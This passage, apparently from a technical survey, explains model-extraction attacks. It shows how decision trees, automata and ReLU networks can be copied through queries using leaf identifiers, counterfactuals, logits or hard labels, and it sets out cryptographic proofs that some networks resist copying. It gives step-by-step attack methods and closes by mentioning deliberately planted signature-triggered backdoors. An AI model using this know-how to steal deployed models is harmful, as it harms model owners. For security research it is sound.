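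Some services give *robust* counterfactuals, which keep the new label even if the applicant's details change a little more. These lie some distance beyond the boundary instead of on it. If the distance measure is smooth, an attacker who knows that distance needs one robust counterfactual and one ordinary label. Otherwise, the attacker needs d + 1 of each. The extra margin therefore at most doubles the number of queries.

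Counterfactuals reveal less than scores in one respect. Like hard labels, they don't show how confident the target is.

The proofs also assume that the service finds the exact nearest point and that features can take any real value. A real lender might suggest only changes that an applicant could make, or stop at a chosen score past the boundary. *DualCF* (2022) handles the second case by also querying the service for the counterfactual of the counterfactual. The two answers lie on opposite sides of the boundary, on a line perpendicular to it, and for a linear model they are enough to build a copy that agrees with the target on every input. Nobody had extended that guarantee to non-linear models when *DualCF* appeared. If the boundary is curved, a counterfactual gives the boundary's position and direction at only one point, so the attacker has to query elsewhere to trace the rest.

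## Which classifiers and neural networks are provably easy to copy?

The table lists the main classes of model that researchers have proved, or claimed, can be copied with a manageable number of queries. In the table, d is the number of input features, and "polynomial" means that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the quantities that describe the target, such as its number of neurons. The table also includes linear models for comparison.

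| Target | Answer | Goal reached | Queries | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | hard label | weights to within ε | about d · log(1/ε) | target is exactly linear |
| Logistic regression | score | functional equivalence | d + 1 | precise scores |
| Decision tree, m leaves | leaf identifier | functional equivalence, with thresholds to within ε | at most about 2dm · log₂(1/ε) | every leaf has its own identifier |
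| Decision tree, m leaves | hard label | fidelity of 1 − ε on uniformly random inputs | polynomial in d, m and 1/ε | features have two values |
| Tree or forest, sᵢ thresholds on feature i | nearest counterfactual | functional equivalence | at most 2(s₁ + 1)…(s_d + 1) − 1 | attacker can restrict the search to any box |
| Finite automaton, n states | hard label and equivalence queries | functional equivalence | polynomial in n and the length of the counterexamples | somebody answers equivalence queries |
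| ReLU network, one hidden layer of h neurons | gradient | functional equivalence | about h · log h | no biases, independent weight vectors |
| The same | exact output | small average error on Gaussian inputs | polynomial | limited size of weights and biases |
| The same | exact output | functional equivalence | about hd + h · log(1/δ) | no near-coincidences among the weights, as measured by δ |
| ReLU network, two hidden layers | exact output | functional equivalence | polynomial | the same, and a first layer no wider than the input |
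| Deeper ReLU network | hard label | weights, up to symmetries | polynomial according to one paper, disputed by another | every neuron switches on and off often enough |

### Decision trees

A decision tree with numerical features compares one feature at a time with a threshold. The inputs that reach a given leaf therefore form a box, with each feature confined to a range.

Tramèr and colleagues' 2016 attack, *path finding*, works on decision-tree services that identify the leaf an input reached. The attacker starts with any input and changes one feature while keeping the others fixed, using binary search to find the value at which the leaf identifier changes. Repeating this in both directions for every feature gives the sides of the box that contains all inputs reaching that leaf. The attacker then steps across each side into another leaf and repeats the process, stopping when no new identifiers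 appear.

This search can't miss a leaf. If the attacker has found all the leaves on one side of a test in the tree, at least one of their boxes ends at the test's threshold, and a step across it leads to a leaf on the other side. Applying this argument to every test, from the bottom of the tree up, covers the whole tree. With m leaves and d features, the attacker needs at most 2dm binary searches. For 50 leaves, ten features and thresholds located to within 1/100,000 of each feature's range, that is at most 1,000 searches of 17 queries each.

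Without leaf identifiers, the attacker can't see the border between two leaves of a decision tree with the same label. In the early 1990s, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour proved that hard labels are still enough for high fidelity on uniformly random inputs if every feature is binary.

Write the features and labels as −1 and +1. Any function of them is then a sum of products of features, each with a coefficient. For example, a tree that outputs +1 if x₁ = 1, and otherwise outputs x₂, computes

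f(x) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ possible products, but a small tree depends mostly on a few of them. The function that equals 1 on a single leaf and 0 elsewhere is a product of factors ½(1 ± xᵢ), and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 1. For a tree with m leaves, they therefore add up to at most m. If the attacker keeps only coefficients of size ε/m or more, she keeps at most m²/ε of them, and the squares of the ones she drops add up to at most ε. That sum is the mean squared error on uniformly random inputs, so the sign of the shortened formula is wrong on at most a fraction ε of them. For 20 leaves and ε = 0.01, she needs at most 40,000 coefficients.

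To find them, she sorts the products into groups according to which of the first k features they contain. She can estimate the sum of squared coefficients in a group from the target's labels on pairs of inputs that match in all the remaining features. She drops groups with a negligible sum, splits the others by the next feature, and repeats. Since the squared coefficients add up to 1, only a limited number of groups can remain after each round. The method is closely related to the attack on the secret bit string, and it also depends on constructed inputs.

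The guarantee covers only uniformly random inputs. A leaf behind 30 tests receives about one random input in a billion, so a copy can be wrong about that leaf and still meet the guarantee. If most real customers reach that leaf, such a copy will be useless for predicting how the target treats them.

### How much an attacker pays for not knowing the tree

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to copy a model perfectly using counterfactual explanations. The attacker sends the service an input and a box, and the service returns the nearest input inside the box that has a different label.

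The attacker starts by querying the centre of the whole input space. In one of the paper's examples, with two features between 0 and 1, the query (0.5, 0.5) returns the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4). This reveals a threshold at x₂ = 0.4, so the attacker splits the space there and queries the centre of each part. If the service finds no counterfactual in a box, all the inputs in it have the same label, and the attacker needs no more queries there. No number of ordinary labels could prove this for a box of real numbers.

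Khouna and colleagues judge the attack by *competitive analysis*, a method from the study of robots that map unknown buildings. It compares the number of queries the attacker needs with the number needed by somebody who already knows the tree and only has to prove it correct. If feature i has sᵢ thresholds, and there are n thresholds in total, their formula for the worst-case ratio simplifies to

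(2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_d + 1) − 1) / (2n + 1).

The table shows what this means for a few trees.

| Thresholds | Attacker, worst case | Somebody who knows the tree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on each of 2 features | 71 | 21 | 3.4 |
| 1 on each of 10 features | 2,047 | 21 | 97 |
| 1 on each of 20 features | 2,097,151 | 41 | 51,150 |

The attacker makes extra queries because some thresholds matter in only one part of the space. She splits the entire current box at each threshold she finds, so she may have to find the next threshold separately in every piece. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that repeatedly divides the space can guarantee a better ratio, whichever points it queries.

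Trees trained on real data were much easier to copy than the worst case. On models trained with census, credit and criminal-justice data, the attack made perfect copies with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path finding. It also copied random forests, which combine the votes of many trees and so have no single leaf for a service to identify. The number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, probably because the trees in a large forest partly duplicate one another.

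Comparing the query counts overstates the new attack's advantage, though. The service must solve an optimisation problem over the whole model for each counterfactual, while path finding uses ordinary predictions with a leaf number attached. A lender that explains its decisions also has no obvious reason to let applicants choose the box.

### Finite automata

A *finite automaton* reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. Many programs that check whether text fits a pattern work this way.

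Angluin published the standard method for learning automata, L*, in 1987. It uses the fact that two beginnings of a string lead to different states if some ending makes the automaton accept one and reject the other. For example, if the target accepts strings with an even number of 1s, the beginnings "1" and "11" lead to different states, because adding the ending "1" gives "11", which the target accepts, and "111", which it rejects. The learner uses membership queries to fill in a table of beginnings and endings, then builds an automaton with one state for each different row.

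The table shows only differences that the learner's strings have exposed. Consider an automaton with 42 states that accepts one secret string of 40 bits and rejects everything else. Until the learner tries that string, every entry is a rejection, so her automaton has a single state and rejects everything. Finding the string with membership queries alone can take about 1.1 trillion attempts.

A learner can find the secret string with one equivalence query. It proposes the one-state automaton, and the oracle replies with the only string that this automaton misclassifies, which is the secret string. Each counterexample leads the learner to at least one new state, so n equivalence queries are enough for a target with n states. But the oracle has to compare two complete automata to answer, whereas a prediction service only runs its model on the input it receives.

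Angluin showed that a learner can test random strings instead. Before accepting her k-th proposal, she checks it on

(ln(1/δ) + k · ln 2) / ε

strings. For a ten-state target with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the checks take at most about 6,800 strings in total. There is then at least a 95% chance that the copy agrees with the target on 99% of strings from the same distribution. The learner has settled for fidelity instead of functional equivalence, and a secret 40-bit string would almost certainly stay hidden.

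### What a change of slope reveals about a neuron

If the input to a ReLU network with one hidden layer moves along a straight line, each neuron's weighted sum rises or falls at a constant rate. It therefore crosses zero exactly once, unless the line runs parallel to the neuron's boundary. The network's output changes linearly between these crossings and has a kink at each one.

The network used to illustrate gradient queries in the last section was

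f(x) = 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − 3x₂).

At the point (3, 1), the second neuron's sum is 0. The table shows the slope of the output just before and just after this point, along each of three directions. An attacker who sees precise outputs can measure each slope with two nearby queries.

| Direction | Slope before | Slope after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 2 | −3 |
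| (1, 1) | 6 | 4 | −2 |

The first neuron is active on both sides, so its contribution cancels and the change comes from the second. The changes are 1 and 3, so the second neuron's second weight is three times its first in absolute value. If both weights had the same sign, the change in the diagonal direction would be 4. It is 2, so the signs differ, and the weight vector points along (1, −3) or (−1, 3).

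No measurement at the kink can decide between these two. A neuron that computes max(0, z) and one that computes max(0, −z) bend by the same amount at the same place, and the difference between them is

max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z,

which has no kink at all. To find the sign, the attacker has to use information from elsewhere in the input space.

### Three guarantees for one hidden layer

Several groups have turned this idea into theorems, which differ in the networks they cover and how good a copy they promise.

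Milli and colleagues' gradient attack makes an exact copy, but only if the hidden layer is no wider than the input.

*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an algorithm for copying these networks, whatever their weights and width, using only their output values. The copy has a mean squared error of at most ε on Gaussian inputs. The query count and running time are polynomial in the input dimension, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and 1/ε. At the time, nobody knew a polynomial-time method for learning such networks from random examples, and several lower bounds suggested that none exists.

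They can't promise an exact copy because a network can hide a kink. With one input, the network

max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − s) − max(0, 2x − 2a − s)

outputs 0 everywhere except between a and a + s, where it has a small bump. Binary search for the bump fails, since the slope is 0 at both ends of the line and almost certainly 0 in the middle, which gives no hint about where to look next. The attacker needs on the order of 1/s queries to find it. A narrow bump hardly affects the average error unless it is very tall, and a tall bump requires large weights. This is why the query count has to depend on the size of the weights, and why it grows with a power of 1/ε and not with its logarithm, as it does for halfspaces.

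Chen and colleagues show that such troublesome bumps arise only from clusters of nearly identical neurons whose effects mostly cancel. A much smaller group of neurons can replace each cluster, so the attacker doesn't need to recover every neuron in it.

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, assume that these coincidences don't occur and can then exactly copy a network of any width. They need on the order of hd + h · log(1/δ) queries, where δ measures how close the network comes to a coincidence such as two kinks in nearly the same place. They can pick either sign for each neuron because a wrong choice changes the output by a linear function, as the identity above shows. Adding one linear function to the copy corrects all the wrong choices.

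Mathematically, the exclusion is mild, because adding random noise of size at most 2⁻ᵈ to every weight makes the network regular enough for the polynomial bound, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵈ. The noise would give the flat stretches on either side of the bump slightly different slopes, so binary search would work again. But the theorem treats the target's answers as exact real numbers. For a network with 784 inputs, 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ is about 10⁻²³⁶, and the standard 64-bit number format keeps only about 16 significant digits, so an attacker on a real computer might still miss a bump that she could find with exact answers.

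### Two hidden layers

Daniely and Granot also prove a polynomial bound for networks with two hidden layers. They call these networks "three-layer" in their title because they count the output layer. The attacker has to work out which layer caused each kink. A first-layer neuron switches along a flat surface in the input space. A second-layer neuron switches along a surface that bends wherever it crosses one of those flat surfaces, because the neuron's inputs change there.

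Daniely and Granot require two conditions besides the absence of coincidences. The first layer must have no more neurons than the network has inputs, so that the attacker can control each neuron separately. The network's output must also respond to every change in the first layer's output, whatever the current input. They show that this second condition holds for most weights if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. The guarantee may not apply to the many real networks whose layers stay the same width or get narrower.

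The theorem doesn't specify the polynomial's exponent, so an attacker can't use it to work out how many queries to plan for. It does show that the query count for these networks isn't exponential. The hidden-behaviour networks that need about 2⁸⁰ queries also have two hidden layers, but they violate the theorem's second condition because their output is 0 almost everywhere and doesn't respond to changes there.

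### About twelve queries per parameter

Jagielski and colleagues (2020) measured how many queries it takes in practice to recover the weights of networks with one hidden layer that classify handwritten digits.

| Parameters | Queries | Fidelity on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 2^17.2 (about 151,000) | 100% |
| 25,000 | 2^18.2 (about 301,000) | 100% |
| 50,000 | 2^19.2 (about 602,000) | 100% |
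| 100,000 | 2^20.2 (about 1.2 million) | 99.98% |

The attack used about 12 queries per parameter at every size. It kept the number low partly by avoiding long binary searches. If a stretch of line contains a single kink, the straight pieces on either side meet at the kink when extended. A few queries therefore locate it to more than 20 bits of precision, and one more confirms that there was only one kink.

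The attack required 64-bit logits and a hidden layer narrower than the input. Under these conditions the copies were very precise, with first-layer weights correct to 23 bits on average. Results were the same for networks trained on CIFAR-10, because the attack never uses natural images.

Errors became more common as the networks grew. About one slope measurement in 10,000 was badly wrong, which produced a wrong weight. The wrong weight produced a wrong bias, which affected the neuron's output on every input. In the worst case, a copy with 128 hidden neurons had only 80% fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues repaired the copy by keeping the recovered weights fixed and training the remaining parameters on the target's outputs, which raised fidelity to 99.75%. With this step, they copied networks of 400,000 parameters at 99.31% fidelity, using about 4.8 million queries.

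Copying the smallest of these networks took roughly as many queries as labelling a tenth of ImageNet with the Instagram-trained classifier, which is about 15,000 times larger.

### Deeper networks, with logits

Jagielski and colleagues listed three obstacles to copying deeper networks. Kinks from all the layers are mixed together, the attacker can influence a deep neuron only through the layers before it, and small errors in one layer make the next layer's errors larger.

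Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov partly overcame these obstacles in 2020, using a polynomial number of queries. But for most networks their method had to try the possible combinations of signs in a layer, which takes exponential time. In 2024, a team led by Isaac Canales-Martínez presented a method at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt that avoids this exponential search. They recovered the signs in a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.25 million parameters, relying on the 2020 method for the rest of the weights.

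Those attacks use 64-bit logits. They and the hard-label attacks below generally assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any real numbers as input, and that the target is a fully connected ReLU network, in which every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. Work in 2026 began to relax these assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the architecture.

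### The dispute over hard labels

A service that returns only labels hides the kinks, because a small change in the output usually leaves the label unchanged. The first attack on deep networks in this setting, by Chen, Dong and others in 2024, took exponential time and handled at most four hidden neurons.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), presented at Eurocrypt 2025, claims an attack that needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial time. The attack studies the boundary between two labels. This boundary is flat where no neuron switches on or off and usually bends where one does, so the bends indirectly reveal where neurons switch.

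Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, and reported recovering all the parameters. However, the test was not a complete attack. For each layer, they assumed that they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly, and they calculated slopes from the target's own weights instead of measuring them through queries. They also left out the time for working out which bends belong to the same neuron, which they estimated at weeks for a simple implementation. They disclosed these limits and described a complete attack through queries alone as future work.

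A polynomial number of queries can also be very large. With labels alone, measuring the direction of one flat piece of the boundary takes a binary search for each of the 3,072 inputs, or about 120,000 labels at 40 per search. Carlini and colleagues mention about a million bends, each with a flat piece on either side. That suggests a total on the order of 10¹¹ labels, or over 100,000 per parameter, compared with 12 for the shallow networks when the attacker sees logits. This is a rough estimate, and a better implementation could need far fewer.

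*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, presented at the CRYPTO conference in 2026, challenges the claim that hard-label extraction is polynomial. The attack can recover a neuron only if it finds places where that neuron switches, and these are rare if the neuron is active for nearly every input. The paper calls such neurons *persistent*, and calls neurons that are nearly always inactive *dead*. Ignoring a dead neuron does little harm because it almost always outputs 0. But a persistent neuron keeps feeding the next layer, so leaving it out distorts everything after it.

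To see how common the problem is, Akira Ito, Takayuki Miura and Yosuke Todo, who wrote the paper, trained networks with 20 layers of weights and 256 neurons in each hidden layer. In each layer, they measured the lowest probability of any neuron being active and the lowest probability of any neuron being inactive. Both fell exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends in each network and found that a neuron's share of them was roughly proportional to how often it switched. A neuron that is off for one input in a million therefore accounts for about a thousandth as many bends as one that is off for one input in a thousand.

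Collecting more bends doesn't make up for a missing persistent neuron. When *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* left one such neuron out of the ninth layer, the errors in the tenth layer's recovered weights shrank at first as more bends were collected, then levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but the attacker can't choose the target's width.

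The evidence for exponential growth comes from measurements on one kind of network, trained on two simple image datasets and queried with Gaussian inputs. It doesn't establish a lower bound for all possible attacks. But because hidden-behaviour networks exist, no attack could be polynomial for every network. Carlini and colleagues accepted that their attack could fail on unusual networks, but thought normal training was unlikely to produce them. The disagreement is therefore about how ordinary deep networks behave, and the critics have the better evidence, at least for plain 20-layer networks.

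The critics' remedy makes the practical difference smaller. They assume that a persistent neuron stays active and recover its effect from the next layer. The resulting copy is wrong only on inputs that switch the neuron off, which the attacker will hardly ever encounter. An attacker may therefore reach nearly perfect fidelity on the tested distribution without the exponentially many queries that exact functional equivalence may require.

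### What attackers have actually recovered

In September 2026 the same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, reported what they believe is the first complete hard-label attack on trained deep networks that uses only queries. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, they copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Every copy agreed with its target on over 98% of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs, but this doesn't directly measure agreement on real images.

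These networks have about 14,000 parameters, far fewer than the 935,370 in the 2025 test. Carlini and colleagues have since added a complete query-based attack to their paper, but Ito and colleagues point out that it targeted a network whose weights didn't come from training.

The computation needed for some steps of extraction is falling quickly. Ito and colleagues' new method for finding signs needs no extra queries in most cases, and it got 506 of 510 signs right in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the step that Carlini and colleagues left out of their timing, and reports extraction several orders of magnitude faster. It also extends the method to LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s in which many neurons share weights.

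Deployed models are much larger. The Instagram-trained classifier from 2019 had about 200 times as many parameters as the network in the 2025 test and about 14,000 times as many as the networks that Ito and colleagues copied. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, has about 500,000 times as many parameters as those networks.

The differences go beyond size. The 2025 target classified only 52% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which is typical of fully connected networks on this task. Carlini and colleagues note that a vision transformer had reached 99.5%. Transformers multiply input-dependent quantities together, so their outputs aren't made of straight pieces and the theorems about kinks don't apply. A language model also accepts only tokens, so an attacker can't move its input gradually along a line.

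## Which models are provably hard to copy?

A proof that a model is hard to copy has to rule out every efficient attack, meaning every attack that runs in polynomial time. Deep networks have resisted most attacks so far, but that isn't a proof, since somebody may find a better attack. The standard argument goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper on PAC learning and relies on a cryptographic object called a *pseudorandom function*.

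A pseudorandom function is a family of functions f_s, one for each secret key s. Anyone who knows the key can compute f_s(x) quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell f_s, for a randomly chosen s, from a truly random function, even if it can query the function on any inputs it chooses. Cryptographers believe such families exist, but nobody has proved it.

### From prediction to code-breaking

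A truly random function on n bits is a table with 2ⁿ rows, each filled in by tossing a fair coin. Seeing one row reveals nothing about any other. Suppose a learner queries q different inputs and then has to predict the function's value on a random input. With probability q/2ⁿ it has already queried that input and knows the answer. Otherwise it is right half the time, whatever method it uses. Its chance of being right is at most

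q/2ⁿ + ½ · (1 − q/2ⁿ) = ½ + q/2ⁿ⁺¹.

For n = 100 and a billion queries, the advantage over guessing is about 4 × 10⁻²².

Now suppose somebody invents an efficient learner that predicts a pseudorandom function with 51% accuracy, whatever the key. Alice can use it to find out what is in a sealed box:

1. She runs the learner and passes each of its queries to the box.
2. When the learner has finished, she picks 40,000 new inputs at random and asks it to predict their values.
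3. She queries the box on the same inputs and counts the correct predictions.

She expects 20,000 correct predictions, give or take about 100, if the box contains a random function, and 20,400 if it contains the pseudorandom function. With a cut-off of 20,200, she identifies the function correctly about 98% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart. So the learner can't exist, and neither can one with any other advantage large enough to detect in polynomial time.

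The argument holds whether the learner's copy is a network, a decision tree or any other program that runs efficiently. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) calls such results *representation-independent*.

However, the obstacle is computing time, as with the noisy secret string, and the result does not show that copying takes many queries. For a 128-bit key, about 9,200 random examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that any key fitting all of them gives a copy with at least 99% fidelity. Finding such a key is infeasible, so an efficient attacker can do no better on fidelity than tossing a coin. The hidden-behaviour networks, by contrast, were hard to copy only if the copy had to be exact.

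### Circuits, formulas and automata

Any hypothesis class that contains a pseudorandom function is hard to copy. Valiant applied this to Boolean circuits, which can compute anything an ordinary program can compute efficiently. He assumed only that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

Later results cover much simpler classes. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed that circuits with five layers of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions, if factoring certain products of two primes is hard. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, so it is a neuron with equal weights and a threshold.

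*When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) uses public-key encryption instead of pseudorandom functions. Suppose the target model is a program that decrypts a message into a single bit. An attacker can make her own labelled examples by encrypting random bits with the public key, and each membership query asks for the decryption of a string she chooses. If she could then predict the label of a new encrypted message, she would have broken the encryption. Cryptographers had already designed systems to withstand attackers who can request decryptions, so any class of models that can express such a system's decryption program is hard to copy.

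Angluin and Kharitonov used this approach to prove that Boolean formulas, threshold circuits of some constant depth and several kinds of automata are hard to copy. The proof needs only one of three assumptions, such as that nobody can efficiently invert RSA encryption.

Small changes to a class of models can determine whether it is hard to learn. Deterministic automata are learnable with queries, as the last section explained, but nondeterministic automata, which can follow several paths at once, are hard. Deterministic automata can also become hard if the learner may query only inputs from a restricted set. Formulas that mention each variable only once are learnable, while formulas that mention each variable up to three times are as hard as formulas in general.

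The number three comes from a construction that works on any formula. It gives each occurrence of a variable its own copy, so the formula uses every copy once. It then adds a test that all the copies of a variable are equal, which uses every copy twice more, for a total of three. The new formula accepts an input only if it passes the test and satisfies the original formula. Because the new formula rejects every input whose copies disagree, an attacker who queries such inputs learns nothing she couldn't have worked out herself.

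Angluin and Kharitonov used a similar idea for formulas in *conjunctive normal form*, which are lists of conditions that must all hold. They added a digital signature to each input and made the formula reject any input without a valid signature. A learner who can't forge signatures gets a rejection for every input it hasn't already seen among its random examples, so its queries are useless. If suitable one-way functions exist, these formulas are therefore either learnable without queries or hard to learn even with them. The learnable case has a technical limit on how complicated the data can be. Nobody knew in 1991 which case was true.

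### How real-valued inputs can leak a secret

These results concern functions of bits, but many neural networks accept any real numbers as inputs. A network that computes a pseudorandom function on bits also returns an output for an input such as 0.3, and that output could reveal the key.

Shamir, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the danger with a single neuron:

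max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

When the inputs are bits, the model outputs 1 for the string 101 and 0 for the other seven strings. An attacker who doesn't know which string is special and sends only bits may have to try nearly all of them. If she can send any numbers, she starts from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and adds 3 to one input at a time. The outputs are 2.5, 0 and 2.5. A positive output means the special string has a 1 in that position, and 0 means it has a 0, so three queries reveal 101. With 100 inputs, she needs 100 queries instead of up to about 2¹⁰⁰.

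A neural network that implements a real cipher can also be vulnerable. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) translated the encryption standard AES-128 into a ReLU network in the most natural way. The network encrypted bits correctly, but the researchers recovered its secret key in every test by sending it numbers other than 0 and 1.

### Hard to copy with six hidden layers

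*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that some ReLU networks are hard to copy even for an attacker who can query them on any real-valued input. The proof builds on a construction that Daniely and Vardi designed for attackers who see only random examples (*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, 2021).

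The construction surrounds a pseudorandom function f with two protective steps. First, a ramp turns each input zⱼ into a bit. It outputs 0 below −δ and 1 above δ, and rises in a straight line in between, because a ReLU network can't make a sudden jump. Second, the network subtracts a penalty for every input close to 0. The penalty is 1 if zⱼ is between −δ and δ, and it falls to 0 at a distance of 2δ. The network's output is

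max(0, f(ramp(z)) − total penalty).

The table shows three queries to a network with three inputs and δ = 0.1.

| Input z | Penalty | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −1.5, 0.3) | 0 | f(1, 0, 1) |
| (0.8, −1.5, 0.15) | 0.5 | max(0, f(1, 0, 1) − 0.5) |
| (0.8, −1.5, 0.05) | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the ramp turns 0.05 into 0.75, which isn't a bit. The value of f at that point might reveal the key, but the penalty cancels it. (If f can exceed 1 between the bit strings, the penalty has to be larger.) In the other two rows, the ramp produces bits, and anyone can calculate the penalty without the key.

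An attacker who can query f only on bits could therefore work out the network's answer to any real-valued query. Real-valued queries give her no extra power, so an efficient method for copying the network would also predict the pseudorandom function. Angluin and Kharitonov's formulas reject malformed inputs for the same reason.

The penalty must not affect too many queries, or the network would output 0 most of the time and be easy to copy. With 128 Gaussian inputs and δ = 0.00005, it affects about 1% of queries. On the rest, the output is a pseudorandom bit. According to the theorem, no efficient attacker can make a copy with a mean squared error as low as 1/16 on Gaussian inputs. A copy that always outputs ½ has an error of about 1/4.

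The depth required depends on how simple a pseudorandom function can be. If a network with L hidden layers can compute one on bits, the protected version needs L + 2 hidden layers. The simplest known candidate based on a widely believed assumption needs four, so the theorem applies to networks with six or more hidden layers.

That candidate relies on the *decisional Diffie–Hellman* assumption (DDH). Suppose somebody picks secret numbers a and b and publishes gᵃ and gᵇ, where g is a public element of a suitable group. DDH is the assumption that, given gᵃ and gᵇ, no efficient algorithm can tell gᵃᵇ from a random power of g. Another family of candidates relies on *Learning with Errors*, the assumption that linear equations modulo a whole number look random once they contain small errors. It resembles the noisy parity problem, with larger numbers in place of bits. These candidates also give hard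 networks of some constant depth, but Chen and colleagues don't work out the depth.

Because of the hidden-behaviour networks, no polynomial-time attack can copy every deep ReLU network exactly. If either assumption is true, no efficient attack can even achieve a small average error on all of them.

The proof treats inputs and outputs as exact real numbers. Gerault and colleagues protected their AES network with a similar ramp and penalty, and proved it secure under the same assumption. A few months later, Kim and Lee recovered a key from the protected network with 128 queries (*Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, 2026). They found an input value that, because of rounding, the ramp fails to turn into a bit. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tried, from 16 to 64 bits, so higher precision doesn't help.

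Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 before the ramp blocks this attack, but nobody has proved that the repaired network is secure on a real computer. Kim and Lee didn't attack the networks of Chen and colleagues, whose theorem also assumes exact arithmetic.

### Hard from examples, easy from queries

Most of the paper by Chen and colleagues concerns a weaker attacker, who sees only random Gaussian inputs and the model's answers to them. Two hidden layers are enough to make copying provably hard for this attacker. An earlier proof by Daniely and Vardi needed three, under a different assumption.

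The two-layer result uses functions defined by a secret list of whole numbers. Each function multiplies each input number by the matching secret number, adds up the products, keeps the remainder after dividing by, say, 1,000, and rounds it to the nearest hundred. *Learning with Rounding* is the assumption that, on random inputs, nobody can efficiently tell the function's outputs from random outputs.

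An attacker who can choose the queries can easily find the secret. Suppose the first number in w is 437, and the attacker sets every input except the first to 0.

| First input | Product | Remainder | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43,700 | 700 | 700 |
| 10 | 4,370 | 370 | 400 |
| 1 | 437 | 437 | 400 |

The first answer shows that the number ends in 7. The second shows that it ends in 37, since 27 would have given 300 and 47 would have given 500. The third gives the remaining digit, so a secret list of 100 numbers takes 300 queries. Chen and colleagues' two-layer networks output these rounded values, multiplied by a factor the attacker can calculate, so the same queries would work on them.

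A proof that a model is hard to learn from random examples doesn't show that it is safe from an attacker who chooses the inputs, so the next table separates the two kinds of attacker. "Easy" means that some attack takes polynomial time, and "hard" means that no polynomial-time attack reaches a small average error on Gaussian inputs.

| Hidden layers | Random examples | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
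| 1 | no efficient method known for all such networks | easy |
| 2 | hard if Learning with Rounding is hard | easy under Daniely and Granot's conditions on the weights, otherwise unknown |
| 3 to 5 | hard on the same assumption | unknown |
| 6 or more | hard on the same assumption | hard if DDH holds |

The "unknown" entries are as of November 2022. Chen and colleagues thought the gap would be difficult to close completely, because doing so seems closely related to finding the shallowest circuits that can compute a pseudorandom function. Whether depth-three threshold circuits can compute one is a longstanding open question. If they can, networks with five hidden layers are also hard to copy.

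### Would anyone train such a network?

The theorem shows that every efficient attack fails on some networks with 20 hidden layers. The networks used in the proof are built around a secret key, and an attack could fail on all of them and still copy every network that anyone has trained. So a company that runs a network of that depth can't conclude from the table that its model is safe.

The owner couldn't have trained one of these networks from data, either. Learning from labelled examples is weaker than learning from chosen queries, so if no efficient learner can predict the function with queries, no efficient training program can find it from examples. The owner would have to pick a key and set the weights by hand.

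A trained model, by contrast, was produced by a learning algorithm that worked, and the ImageNet experiment showed that an attacker with similar inputs can train a good copy on such a model's answers. No theorem guarantees that this will always work, because the target mislabels some inputs and its mistakes may follow no pattern that a learning algorithm can pick up. But the cryptographic results seem unlikely to protect an ordinarily trained model from an attacker who wants task accuracy.

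These hardness proofs might still apply to part of a model. An owner can train a classifier as usual and then add a pseudorandom function that decides some of the answers. According to Gerault and colleagues, making a cryptographic function safe inside a ReLU network takes only a constant number of extra layers, plus extra neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. This is a tiny addition to a large model.

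Suppose a two-class model answers 2% of natural inputs in this way. An efficient attacker can only guess those answers and will get about half of them wrong, so the copy's fidelity can't be much above 99%. The model also becomes less accurate, because its own answers on those inputs are now right only half the time. The owner could limit this loss by choosing inputs on which the classifier was nearly guessing anyway. That would hinder an attacker who wants to predict the model's exact decisions, but one who only wants an accurate classifier would lose little, because the original classifier did barely better than chance on those inputs.

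Some behaviour that is hard to copy is useful in its own right. A model could decrypt its inputs, check that a request comes from an authorised user, or contain a secret backdoor that changes its behaviour when the input carries a valid digital signature. The owner writes these functions into the model instead of learning them from data, so the argument about training doesn't apply to them.

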